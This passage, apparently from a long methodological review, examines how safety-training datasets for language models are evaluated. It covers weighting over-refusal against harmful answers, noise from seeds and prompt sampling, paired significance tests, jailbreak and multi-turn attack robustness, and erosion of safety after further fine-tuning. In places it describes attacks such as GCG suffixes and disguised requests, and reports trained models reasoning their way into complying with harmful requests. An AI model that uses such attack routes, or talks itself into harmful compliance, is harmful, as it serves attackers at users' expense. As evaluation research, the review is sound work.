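These weights assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 alarming-looking requests are harmful. On Llama, switching from LIS to TRIDENT-Edge would then prevent about 2.4 harmful answers and cause about 193 more false refusals, so a harmful answer would have to count about 80 times as much as a false refusal to justify the switch (own calculation). A fair weight therefore depends on who uses the model as well as on how bad each error is.

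Other combined scores also contain a hidden choice about how to weigh refusals against harmful answers. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* weights the XSTest error rates for refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones by 250/450 and 200/450, the shares of those prompts in the test. A model that complies with every prompt therefore has a lower error than one that refuses every prompt (44.4% versus 55.6%, own calculation), only because XSTest contains 50 more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

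### Plotting both rates

Plotting the unsafe rate against the over-refusal rate avoids having to weight them. A model that is lower on both is better for everyone who accepts the tests, but if each model is lower on one, the reader has to decide which rate matters more. LIS is lower on both than the full WildJailbreak dataset, with Llama and with Qwen, so its lead there doesn't depend on F1, though it still depends on the choice of tests. Choosing between LIS and the full TRIDENT sets means choosing between more refusals and more harmful answers, a trade-off that F1 turns into a lead of 11 to 17 points (own calculation).

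Al Hasan and Biswas also argue for measuring both rates. They found almost no correlation between them across their models on OR-Bench (−0.032) and concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially no use for predicting how often it gives harmful answers. That conclusion is too strong, because it depends heavily on Airavata, which refuses by far the most harmless prompts and still gives many harmful answers. Without Airavata, the correlation in their published table is about −0.38 (own calculation), so models that refuse more tend to give fewer harmful answers. The relationship is still too weak to infer one rate from the other, which is reason enough to graph both.

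Large datasets don't look better than small ones when both rates are plotted. Models trained on the full TRIDENT sets refused about as many harmless prompts as models trained on random samples of 2,400 examples.

Developers' own models can have the same problem after far more training. On Wang and colleagues' scale, where a partial refusal earns half a point, Llama 2 would have scored 51.2% with its original system prompt and 78.2% without it, compared with 68.9% for the STAR-1 models (own calculation from the hand labels). *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take spoken requests, found that Qwen3-Omni, a newer model, refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Its results also changed noticeably with the system prompt, so a comparison with an instruct model should state which prompt the testers used.

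## How much of the difference could be chance?

If Wang and colleagues retrained their largest STAR-1 model on the same 1,000 examples, it would probably score a little above or below its original 96.1%, for reasons unrelated to the examples. A lead over another model is evidence about the data only if it is larger than the differences between such repeat runs.

### Four kinds of luck

- The test contains one set of prompts out of many that the researchers could have used, and some sets happen to suit one model better.
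- A model may answer the same prompt differently each time.
- A different training seed changes the order of the training examples and so produces a different model.
- A random sample of a dataset is one draw among many. A curated set also depends on small accidents, such as how a language model scored a borderline example.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the luck of the prompts from the luck of the answers (this is a different Wang from the lead author of STAR-1):

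$$\operatorname{Var}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big(\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big)$$

Here $A$ is a model's score on prompt $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in its answer. The first term on the right side covers differences in difficulty between prompts, and the second covers differences between answers to the same prompt. Rerunning the same test measures only the variation in answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. Every rerun would show the same two-point lead, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

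A model's answers to the same prompt vary a good deal between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures (settings for how random the answers are). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the answers did not all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance). Many of these changes cancel out in an average, so a model's overall score moves much less.

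Wang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most probable token. In Larsen's tests, 5% to 12% of labels still changed at that setting, partly because of rounding in the graphics processors and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and may only replace variation among answers to the same prompt with variation between prompts. He recommends averaging several answers to each prompt. In his example, using two answers instead of one cut the variance by a third.

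The training seed and the choice of subset add further variation, which no number of answers can remove. If a researcher trains one model on each of two datasets, the variance of the difference between their scores is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = 2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + 2\sigma_{\text{subset}}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}^2$$

A larger test set reduces only the error that comes from sampling test prompts. With a single run per dataset, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from better data and how much from a lucky seed or draw of training examples.

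### Nine points from the seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters. They fine-tuned two small instruct models from the Llama and Mistral families on two general instruction datasets with no safety examples. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave every saved model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and recorded the share it fulfilled.

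In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes, this share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a range of 0.09 implies a standard deviation of about 0.04. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.055, so 95% of such differences fall within 0.11 of zero (own calculations). With this much noise, two datasets compared using one run each would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

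Eleven points is a pessimistic threshold because it comes from the widest range among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. It is also imprecise, since five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. A rate near 78% has more room to vary than one near 5%, where most safety-tuned models score. But most of the variation here seems to come from training, because randomness in the answers to 440 prompts would add a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points (own calculation).

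*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for safety training itself, using three recipes on Qwen3-8B and testing after each of 12 passes through the data. Across about 35 comparisons, the largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for the unsafe rate and 8.0 points for refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts. Typical gaps were smaller, but these figures suggest that over-refusal scores, which produce much of LIS's advantage, are less stable than unsafe rates.

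Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave the same safety training to small models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two post-training seeds per run, and measured how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse disguised harmful requests. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The seed changed only the order of the examples, so 19% is a large share, although its 95% interval runs from 11% to 37%.

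### Testing STAR-1's lead

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report repeated training runs or error bars for their safety scores. The published totals still allow a calculation of how much the choice of prompts could matter. If two models have safety rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

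On the 100 prompts of JBB-Behaviors, the largest instruct model gave 97 safe answers and the STAR-1 model gave 99. Chance could easily produce this 2-point lead, since the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points. On the 250 WildJailbreak prompts, the instruct model gave safe answers to 69.6% and the STAR-1 model to 93.6%. The standard error there is 3.3 points, so the 24-point lead is about seven standard errors (own calculations), too large to be plausibly explained by the choice of prompts.

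This formula treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. Since they answered the same prompts, a paired test, which compares them prompt by prompt, is usually more precise. In Miller's version, the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If both tend to fail on the same prompts, $r$ is positive and the error shrinks. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired test, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired test with several answers per problem.

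When responses are labelled safe or unsafe, the paired test can simply count the prompts on which one model's response is safe and the other's is unsafe. It leaves out prompts on which both models succeed or both fail, because those show no difference between them. If the models are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds on a counted prompt, like a coin toss.

The paper reports how many prompts each model failed, but not which ones. On JBB-Behaviors, the instruct model failed three prompts and the STAR-1 model failed one. If that one was among the three, the models differed on two prompts, and the STAR-1 model passed both. If it was a different prompt, they differed on four, and the STAR-1 model passed three of them. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 50% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second. These percentages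 are p-values, and a common convention treats anything below 5% as significant. The table applies the same method to all four benchmarks (own calculations).

| Benchmark | Unsafe answers, instruct | Unsafe answers, STAR-1 | Lead in standard errors (unpaired) | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 50% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% to 63% |
| WildChat | 52 | 31 | 2.5 | 3% or less |
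| WildJailbreak | 76 | 16 | 7.3 | below 0.001% |

There is very strong statistical evidence that this STAR-1 model is safer on WildJailbreak, which accounts for most of its average lead. There is some evidence that it is safer on WildChat's toxic messages, and none that it is safer on plain harmful requests.

These figures hold only if the prompts are unrelated, but WildJailbreak's prompts reuse the same tricks. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard errors here were also three times as large, the WildJailbreak lead would be 2.4 standard errors and the WildChat lead would be 0.8 (own calculation).

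The training seed also affects the comparison. The instruct model is a fixed release, so only the STAR-1 model's score would change if training were repeated with a different seed. If that score varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the extreme case from Fraser and colleagues, the WildJailbreak lead would be about 4.6 standard errors and the WildChat lead about 1.2 (own calculation).

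All five STAR-1 models beat their instruct counterparts on both of these benchmarks, by 20 to 30 points on WildJailbreak and by 5 to 15 on WildChat (own calculation). A lucky seed is very unlikely to explain five leads of that size on WildJailbreak, and the WildChat lead looks more secure than it does from the largest model alone. But all five models answered the same prompts, so an unrepresentative test could still explain the leads. On JBB-Behaviors, the smallest STAR-1 model did one point worse than its instruct counterpart.

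### Equal weights and scores near 100%

Wang and colleagues weight their benchmarks equally, so one answer on JBB-Behaviors moves the safety average by 0.25 points and one on WildChat moves it by 0.07 (own calculation). The equal weighting hardly affects STAR-1's safety lead, but it greatly affects the paper's claim about reasoning, because AIME 2024, a mathematics test with 30 questions, counts as much as MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000.

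One AIME question moves a model's reasoning average by 0.67 points. The smallest model's average fell by 1.2 points after training on STAR-1, and two AIME questions account for all of that. Across the five models, a net loss of five AIME answers out of 150 accounts for about 0.7 of the reported 1.1-point loss (own calculations). The 1.1-point figure depends on too few questions to distinguish a small loss from none.

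Scores near 100% cause a different problem. Three of the five STAR-1 models gave no unsafe answers to the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. But a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time (own calculation), so the result rules out only rates above roughly 1%. Two recipes with true rates of 0.1% and 0.9% would differ by two or three answers on this test, although the second would produce nine times as many harmful answers in use.

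This ceiling can also make a result look more stable than it is. When nearly every answer is safe, repeated runs give almost the same score, even if the models behave differently on harder prompts.

### One run for each dataset

LIS's lead over the full WildJailbreak dataset is based on one published run for each dataset and starting model. The largest difference between seeds in *Safety for Whom?* was 8 points, on XSTest. A change of that size would move LIS's average over five over-refusal tests by only 1.6 points if the other four stayed the same. But a seed that makes a model more cautious would probably raise its refusals on several of the tests, and an average rise of 4.4 points would erase LIS's lead on Llama.

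The version of LIS rebuilt with a further-trained sparse autoencoder has practically no lead on Llama. It shares 914 of its 2,400 examples with the original. Most of the difference between the two versions comes from over-refusal, which rose from 27.7% to 38.3% on PHTest, one of the five tests, while the average unsafe rate stayed almost the same. The new selection of examples may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance. Training both versions with several seeds would show which explanation is right.

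Some of LIS's individual results also depend on very few answers. The percentages that Li and colleagues report for Jailbreak Distillation are consistent with a test of 155 prompts. Llama gave no unsafe answers with LIS and seven with the full WildJailbreak dataset (paired p = 0.016). Qwen gave four and six, a difference that chance could easily produce (own calculations).

### Picking the best of many

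Reporting the best of many settings inflates the result, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. If 108 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points above the average (own calculation), and most of that lead would disappear if the test were repeated.

The figure of 108 comes from the search for LIS's training settings, which tried every combination of six learning rates, three training lengths and six batch sizes. Training on a small dataset can still involve a search that large. The main comparison used other settings, so this search doesn't directly inflate LIS's headline score. Many of the 108 combinations also differed substantially, since the highest learning rate was 50 times the lowest.

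Li and colleagues' search for the best mix of harmful and harmless examples shows signs of noise. With 1,400 harmful examples, raising the number of harmless ones from 800 to 1,000 should have made the model refuse less. Instead, refusals on the 500 harmless validation prompts rose from 2.4% to 4.2%, then fell to 2.0% with 1,200. The rise was nine prompts, or about 1.6 standard errors (own calculation). An equal split may well be sensible, but these runs can't establish that it is better than nearby mixes.

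Chang and colleagues show that retraining a model can change which attack works best on it. They ranked 91 templates for disguising harmful requests by how well each one worked on a given model. The same template ranked first in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in post-training seed, and in 27% of pairs that came from different pretraining runs.

They also corrected for lucky picks in another part of their study. To find the prompts that most often broke a model, they ranked the prompts on half of its answers and measured the failure rate on the other half, so that luck in the ranking could not carry over into the score. Researchers tuning a data recipe could do the same by choosing the settings on one set of prompts, then retraining with the best settings on new seeds and reporting the score on prompts not used to choose them.

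## Does the safety hold on other tests, under attack and after further training?

Retraining with new seeds and scoring on unused prompts shows whether a result is stable under one set of conditions. Once a model is in use, people ask for things no benchmark contains, some keep trying after a refusal, and companies train the model further. Safety is robust if the unsafe rate stays low on other tests, under attack and after further training. Most results for small safety datasets come from lists of English prompts, each asked once, straight after training.

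### A fourth benchmark

Xie and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts as well as on the three benchmarks where the models scored nearly perfectly. The table also includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's model from which s1.1-7B was built.

| Model | Unsafe, average of three benchmarks | Harmful, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, no safety training | 61.7% | 55.1% |
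| with DirectRefusal | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| with STAR-1 | 1.6% | 17.1% |
| with STAR-1, rewritten in the model's own words | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| with R1-ACT | 1.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.2% | 18.6% |

Training on R1-ACT removed 97% of the unsafe answers on the three benchmarks but only 27% of the harmful ones on BeaverTails (own calculation). R1-ACT and STAR-1 tied on the three-benchmark average.

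The comparison with the developer's model changes too. The R1-ACT model is 15.6 points safer than Qwen's instruct model on the three benchmarks but 21.4 points less safe on BeaverTails. STAR-1's lead shrinks from 15.6 points to 1.5 (own calculations). Whether a paper reports that about 1,000 examples beat large-scale tuning could therefore depend on which of these benchmarks it uses.

Part of the gap may come from the use of different judges. Llama Guard, with some manual checking, labelled the answers on the three benchmarks, and a different classifier labelled the BeaverTails answers. That classifier flagged only 1.2% of the DirectRefusal model's answers, so it rarely labels a plain refusal as harmful. It may still flag harmless answers that discuss a sensitive subject, and the R1-ACT model probably gives more of those because it refuses less. Labelling the same answers with both judges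 would show how much of the gap comes from the judges. The differences within the BeaverTails column are easier to interpret, because the same classifier labelled all of those answers.

### Four models and 1,840 prompts

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, examined how much such conclusions depend on the benchmark and the evaluator. They trained instruct models on harmless tasks and measured the effect on the models' safety, but didn't compare safety datasets.

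The study used two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion). The five training sets were general instructions, mathematics word problems, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes-or-no reading questions. The study trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which makes 400 saved models (own calculation).

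The harmful prompts were 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 200 from XSTest, and 500 that GPT-4o had classed as clearly harmful from a larger BeaverTails collection that also contains innocent prompts. Llama Guard 3 labelled whether each answer was harmful, and SORRY-Bench's classifier labelled whether it complied with the prompt.

Whether training on mathematics problems made the 8-billion-parameter Llama safer depended on the benchmark. The trained model gave far fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more on the 500 clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts.

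The two evaluators also disagreed. On models trained on general instructions, compliance was usually higher than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with safe information. On the smallest Llama, harmfulness often fell over the five passes while compliance rose. A paper could therefore report that the model became safer or less safe, depending on which evaluator it used.

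The table shows Llama Guard's harmful rate before and after training on the four tasks with checkable answers. For each task, it gives the rate for the version that was most accurate on that task.

| Model | Before | Mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
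| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The alarming multiple-choice figures for the Qwen models partly reflect how the answers were labelled. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that some of the trained models replied to safety prompts with a single letter, as they had learned to do for science questions. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. The researchers recommend always measuring how coherent the answers are, or rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the training task.

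The results also depended on the model and on when it was tested. Safety generally worsened in the first pass or two through the training data and then improved. SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning, lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's harmful rate after mathematics training from 6.9% to 3.2% with little loss of accuracy. But on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen trained on science, the most accurate SafeLoRA version had a higher harmful rate than ordinary LoRA (9.7% against 5.7%).

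These were all small models trained with LoRA. But the same doubts apply to a small safety dataset tested on one or two benchmarks with one judge, and the differences between competing safety datasets are often no larger than those in this table.

### Attacks that respond to the model

Researchers usually test resistance to attack with a fixed list of disguised requests. Such a list is easy to run and tests every model on the same requests, but these are typically ones that worked on other models. A new model may pass because its training data contained the same disguises, or because the list happens to miss its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that changing only the post-training seed can change which disguise works best on a model.

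A real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 5% and attempts are independent, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 64% of the time (own calculation). Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests however they are worded. A score on a fixed list can therefore mislead. Suppose one model always fails on the same 5% of requests and another fails on a random 5% each time. Both score 5% on the list, but after twenty attempts at every request, the first has failed on 5% of the requests and the second on 64%.

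An adaptive test, in which the attacker adjusts each new attempt to the model's earlier answers, can distinguish these two models. Both models should face the same number of attempts, and people should check the reported successes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers (own calculation, assuming independent errors). *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such false alarms inflate the reported success of many attacks.

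Researchers should also keep whole types of attack out of both the training data and the prompts used for tuning. WildJailbreak, one of STAR-1's sources, doesn't meet this standard.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the type of attack matters. The team, which had earlier built R1-ACT, tested the released STAR-1 models on plain requests and on four kinds of disguised ones. The 7-billion-parameter model complied with 9% of the plain requests. It complied with 7% and 8% of the requests in two kinds of attack, but with 42% in a third and 52% in WildJailbreak. Five repeat runs at a higher temperature gave similar figures, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain the gap.

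The 52% is hard to reconcile with the original STAR-1 paper, which reported an unsafe rate of 12.4% for the same model on 250 WildJailbreak prompts. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) also tested training on STAR-1, using a Llama reasoning model. The table compares the four teams' results on WildJailbreak.

| Tested by | Model trained on STAR-1 | Judge | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Llama Guard, with manual checks | 4.4% |
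| Wang and colleagues (STAR-1) | DeepSeek 7B | Llama Guard | 12.4% |
| Yong and Bach | Llama 8B | GPT-5 | 21.4% |
| In and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | Majority vote of three models | 52.4% |

Some of this variation comes from the starting models and the training, but much of it probably comes from the testing. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B had an unsafe rate on WildJailbreak of 51.2% in Xie and colleagues' tests and 90.7% in Yong and Bach's. Yong and Bach used a strict standard, counting any answer above the lowest score on a five-point scale as harmful. The two teams may also have sampled different prompts.

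For STAR-1's largest model, In and colleagues report 52.3%, compared with 6.4% in the original paper. The disagreement matters because most of that model's lead over the developer's instruct model comes from this benchmark. The lead may still be real, since In and colleagues did not run the instruct models on the same attacks, and a stricter judge might have raised those models' rates too. Both teams find STAR-1 safer than SafeChain. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on SafeChain's 40,000 examples complied with 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts when In and colleagues tested it.

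More examples of the same kind seem to add little resistance to attack. Yong and Bach added 50 STAR-1 examples to the 1,000 mathematics, science and puzzle examples used to train a reasoning model from an instruct model. With s1.1-7B's recipe, this lowered the unsafe rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%, but the rate was between 14% and 17% under three simple attacks. On WildJailbreak, Llama's unsafe rate was 24.6% with 50 examples and 21.4% with full STAR-1 training. Yong and Bach conclude that training data should include disguised requests as well as plain ones. They describe STAR-1's prompts as plain, though those drawn from WildJailbreak may not be.

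Resistance may not come from careful selection either. A training set built by In and colleagues used 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests drawn at random from SafeChain. They kept one sentence in which the model restates the problem, added an assessment of harm, and ended the reasoning there for harmful requests. Averaged over plain and disguised requests, models trained on this set complied less often than the STAR-1 models at all five sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the rate was 14.3%, compared with 21.3% for STAR-1. The team was testing its own method with its own judges, but the result suggests that the form of the reasoning can matter more than the choice of requests.

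### What remains after more training?

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed ones. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether the size of a safety dataset affects how long its benefits last.

The researchers trained Llama 2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 0, 1,000, 5,000 or all 7,700 safety examples. The smaller safety sets in the table are random samples of the full one. Each safety example paired a harmful prompt from BeaverTails with a response from Llama 2's chat model. They then trained each model further on other tasks and measured its share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark.

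| Model and later training | No safety data | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before later training | 63.3% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 7B, after 52,000 general instructions | 55.3% | 56.3% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| 7B, after 16,000 chat summaries | 55.7% | 48.7% | 36.7% | 29.7% |
| 7B, after 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 13B, before later training | 71.0% | 28.7% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
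| 13B, after 52,000 general instructions | 49.7% | 59.3% | 53.3% | 38.0% |
| 13B, after 16,000 chat summaries | 85.0% | 80.0% | 76.3% | 53.3% |
| 13B, after 100 harmful examples | 82.3% | 84.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Training on 1,000 safety examples cut the smaller model's harmful rate by about 42 points, but further training on general instructions erased that gain. The full set cut the rate by 60 points, of which 23 remained after the further training (own calculations). On the larger model, the version trained on 1,000 safety examples ended up worse than the one trained on none.

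This is the most direct evidence against relying on a small safety set in a model that others will train further. All the safety data came from one source, and the smaller sets were random samples, so differences in how the examples were written can't explain the result. Judging by the figures, the test seems to have had about 300 prompts, so gaps below roughly 8 points could be chance (own calculation). The gaps between 1,000 and 7,700 safety examples after further training on harmless data are 19 to 27 points.

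Safety examples made up about 2% of the first training mix with the smallest set and 13% with the full one (own calculation), so their larger share may have mattered more than the larger number of different examples. Repeating the same 1,000 examples until they also made up 13% of the mix would separate the two effects. Those 1,000 were a random sample, and the safety from a curated set might last longer. The experiment also needs repeating on a current model, since Llama 2 is old.

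Hsiung and colleagues also tested selecting safety examples by their similarity to the later task, which they measured by comparing the model's internal states for the two. They trained models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples and on the same number of the least similar. Safety lasted better with the dissimilar sets in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was the smaller model with 5,000 safety examples, after training on harmful data. On average, choosing dissimilar examples lowered the final harmful rate by 4.8 points, while moving from a random 1,000 to the full set lowered it by 15.9 (own calculations over both models and all four later tasks). Selecting examples this way also requires knowing the later task in advance, and developers who release open models usually don't know it.

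A small safety set was more useful during the later training. Adding about 480 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection, or 3% of the chat-summary data (own calculation of the count), lowered the harmful rate of the 7B model with 1,000 original safety examples from 48.7% to 6.3%. With general instructions as the later task, the same share lowered the rate from 56.3% to 30.7%. A company that fine-tunes a model can therefore protect much of its safety, but only if it chooses to include a small share of safety examples.

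Large-scale tuning does not guarantee lasting safety either. Yong and Bach found that models which had given harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's prompts did so for 60% to 95% after training on mathematics, science or code. The trained models still classified 95% to 99% of the harmful requests correctly when asked, but some produced reasoning that justified complying, for example by assuming that a user asking how to steal card details was a security professional. With 50 safety examples added, about 37% of the trained model's safe answers still contained such reasoning, although it went on to refuse.

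How much further training on harmless data weakens a model's safety depends heavily on the kind of data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang from STAR-1's lead author) fine-tuned three instruct models on 1,000 ordinary harmless examples, which did little damage to their safety. It also fine-tuned the same models on harmless requests they had tended to refuse, paired with normal helpful answers. Llama Guard flagged none of this second dataset. On a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), responses to harmful requests averaged between 1.0 and 1.7 after the ordinary data and between 1.9 and 2.8 after the second dataset. The models had apparently learned to refuse less in general. Several supporting experiments used only one seed, but the main pattern appeared with all three models and on all three benchmarks.

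Datasets meant to reduce over-refusal also pair helpful answers with harmless requests that look harmful. They usually include refusals of harmful requests too, as LIS does, which probably limits the damage to safety. But too large a share of harmless examples can still make a model less safe. When In and colleagues raised the number of harmless examples in their set of 1,000 from 100 to 500, the 7-billion-parameter model's average compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.3% to 73.4%.

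### Long conversations, other languages and tools

A user can approach a harmful request gradually over several messages. To test this, In and colleagues used a program that adapted each message to the model's previous reply, for up to eight turns. The table shows how many of ten tasks ended with the model complying.

| Model size | No safety training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | In and colleagues' set |
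|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 14B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 32B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The two smaller STAR-1 models never complied, while the largest complied in five of the ten tasks. The original STAR-1 results would suggest the reverse, since the largest model had the highest safety rate on single requests. With only ten tasks, a model that never complies could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 31%, and one that complies in five could have a rate as low as 19% (own calculation, 95% intervals). The tasks also include a profanity-filled rant about inflation, which many developers would be happy to let their model write. The experiment shows that small safety sets can help in long conversations, but not how reliably.

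Evidence on other languages is thinner. In and colleagues say their method preserves multilingual performance, but their Chinese test measures general knowledge rather than safety. Yong and Bach say they did not explore transfer to other languages. Olmo became much less safe when Neuwinger and colleagues translated their requests, so a good English score is a poor guide to safety in other languages, even for a model that has had its developer's full training.

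*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the models it studied, prompts in languages with little available training text were only weakly connected to the representation of harm learned from English, whether the prompts were direct translations or adapted to the local culture. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

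Researchers who want safety in these languages generally add data in them. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) translates 802 English examples into languages such as Chinese, Bengali and Thai, so that the model can learn to treat both versions alike. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes a much larger set of 386,000 examples in nine languages, adapted to local cultures and checked by native speakers. A safety classifier trained on this set did better on non-English benchmarks than classifiers trained on translated English data, and it also worked in languages it had not been trained on. The comparison tested classifiers rather than chat models and didn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that translating a small English set is enough.

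A model that can use tools to send emails, run code or delete files may do harm without writing anything a judge would label unsafe. Each step may also look innocent, so a model trained to refuse alarming requests may not stop. The experiments described here scored written answers, so they don't show whether a small safety set changes what a model does with tools.

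## What evidence would be convincing?

None of the comparisons described so far addresses all of these problems. A study that did would be larger than most studies of safety data, but it could use existing methods. Even the parts that take the fewest resources could refute a weak claim on their own.

### What safety researchers recommend

*Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) examines safety testing stage by stage. It is mainly about attacks and defences, but most of its findings also apply to comparisons of training data.

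Common safety tests contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only some of them, in some papers as few as 40, without explaining the choice. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, its true failure rate could be from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues want new benchmarks to include a small fixed set of prompts for quick experiments, with the full set kept for main claims. They also want benchmark creators to release new hidden prompts regularly and leave out requests that some developers deliberately allow.

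Small technical choices can change how often an attack succeeds. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in several reasonable set-ups. It succeeded on 71% to 85% of the prompts, depending on details such as numerical precision, and on 47% without the system prompt. Two teams could therefore report quite different safety results for the same model without either making an obvious mistake.

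Beyer and colleagues compared two popular classifiers as judges of about 5.3 million answers from 25 models and found biases of up to 24% that depended on the model. They had no human labels for these answers, so the comparison can't show which classifier was right. They also rechecked a published comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful prompts. The safety rates were 87.5% and 78.9% according to an automated judge (p = 0.004), but 92% and 90% according to human labels (p = 0.38). A paired test might have been more sensitive than the unpaired one they used, but most of the gap disappeared with human labels. They recommend using several judges, checking about 100 answers by hand for every new method, and always reporting over-refusal alongside safety.

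Many researchers don't follow even the simplest advice of this kind. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### An attempt at common conditions

Papers are also hard to compare because they use different tests. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 methods for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning. Over 60% of them had been tested on a combination of datasets that nobody else had used.

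The toolkit runs every method under the same conditions, with seven ordinary fine-tuning datasets, a way to mix in harmful examples, and fixed tests of safety and ability. In a demonstration, the ranking of the methods depended on how much harmful data the researchers added. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks succeeded up to 39% of the time against a defence called Lisa, compared with 12% to 25% for plain fine-tuning and for another defence, Vaccine. When 30% of a general instruction dataset was harmful, Lisa did best, with attacks succeeding 18.6% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the other two.

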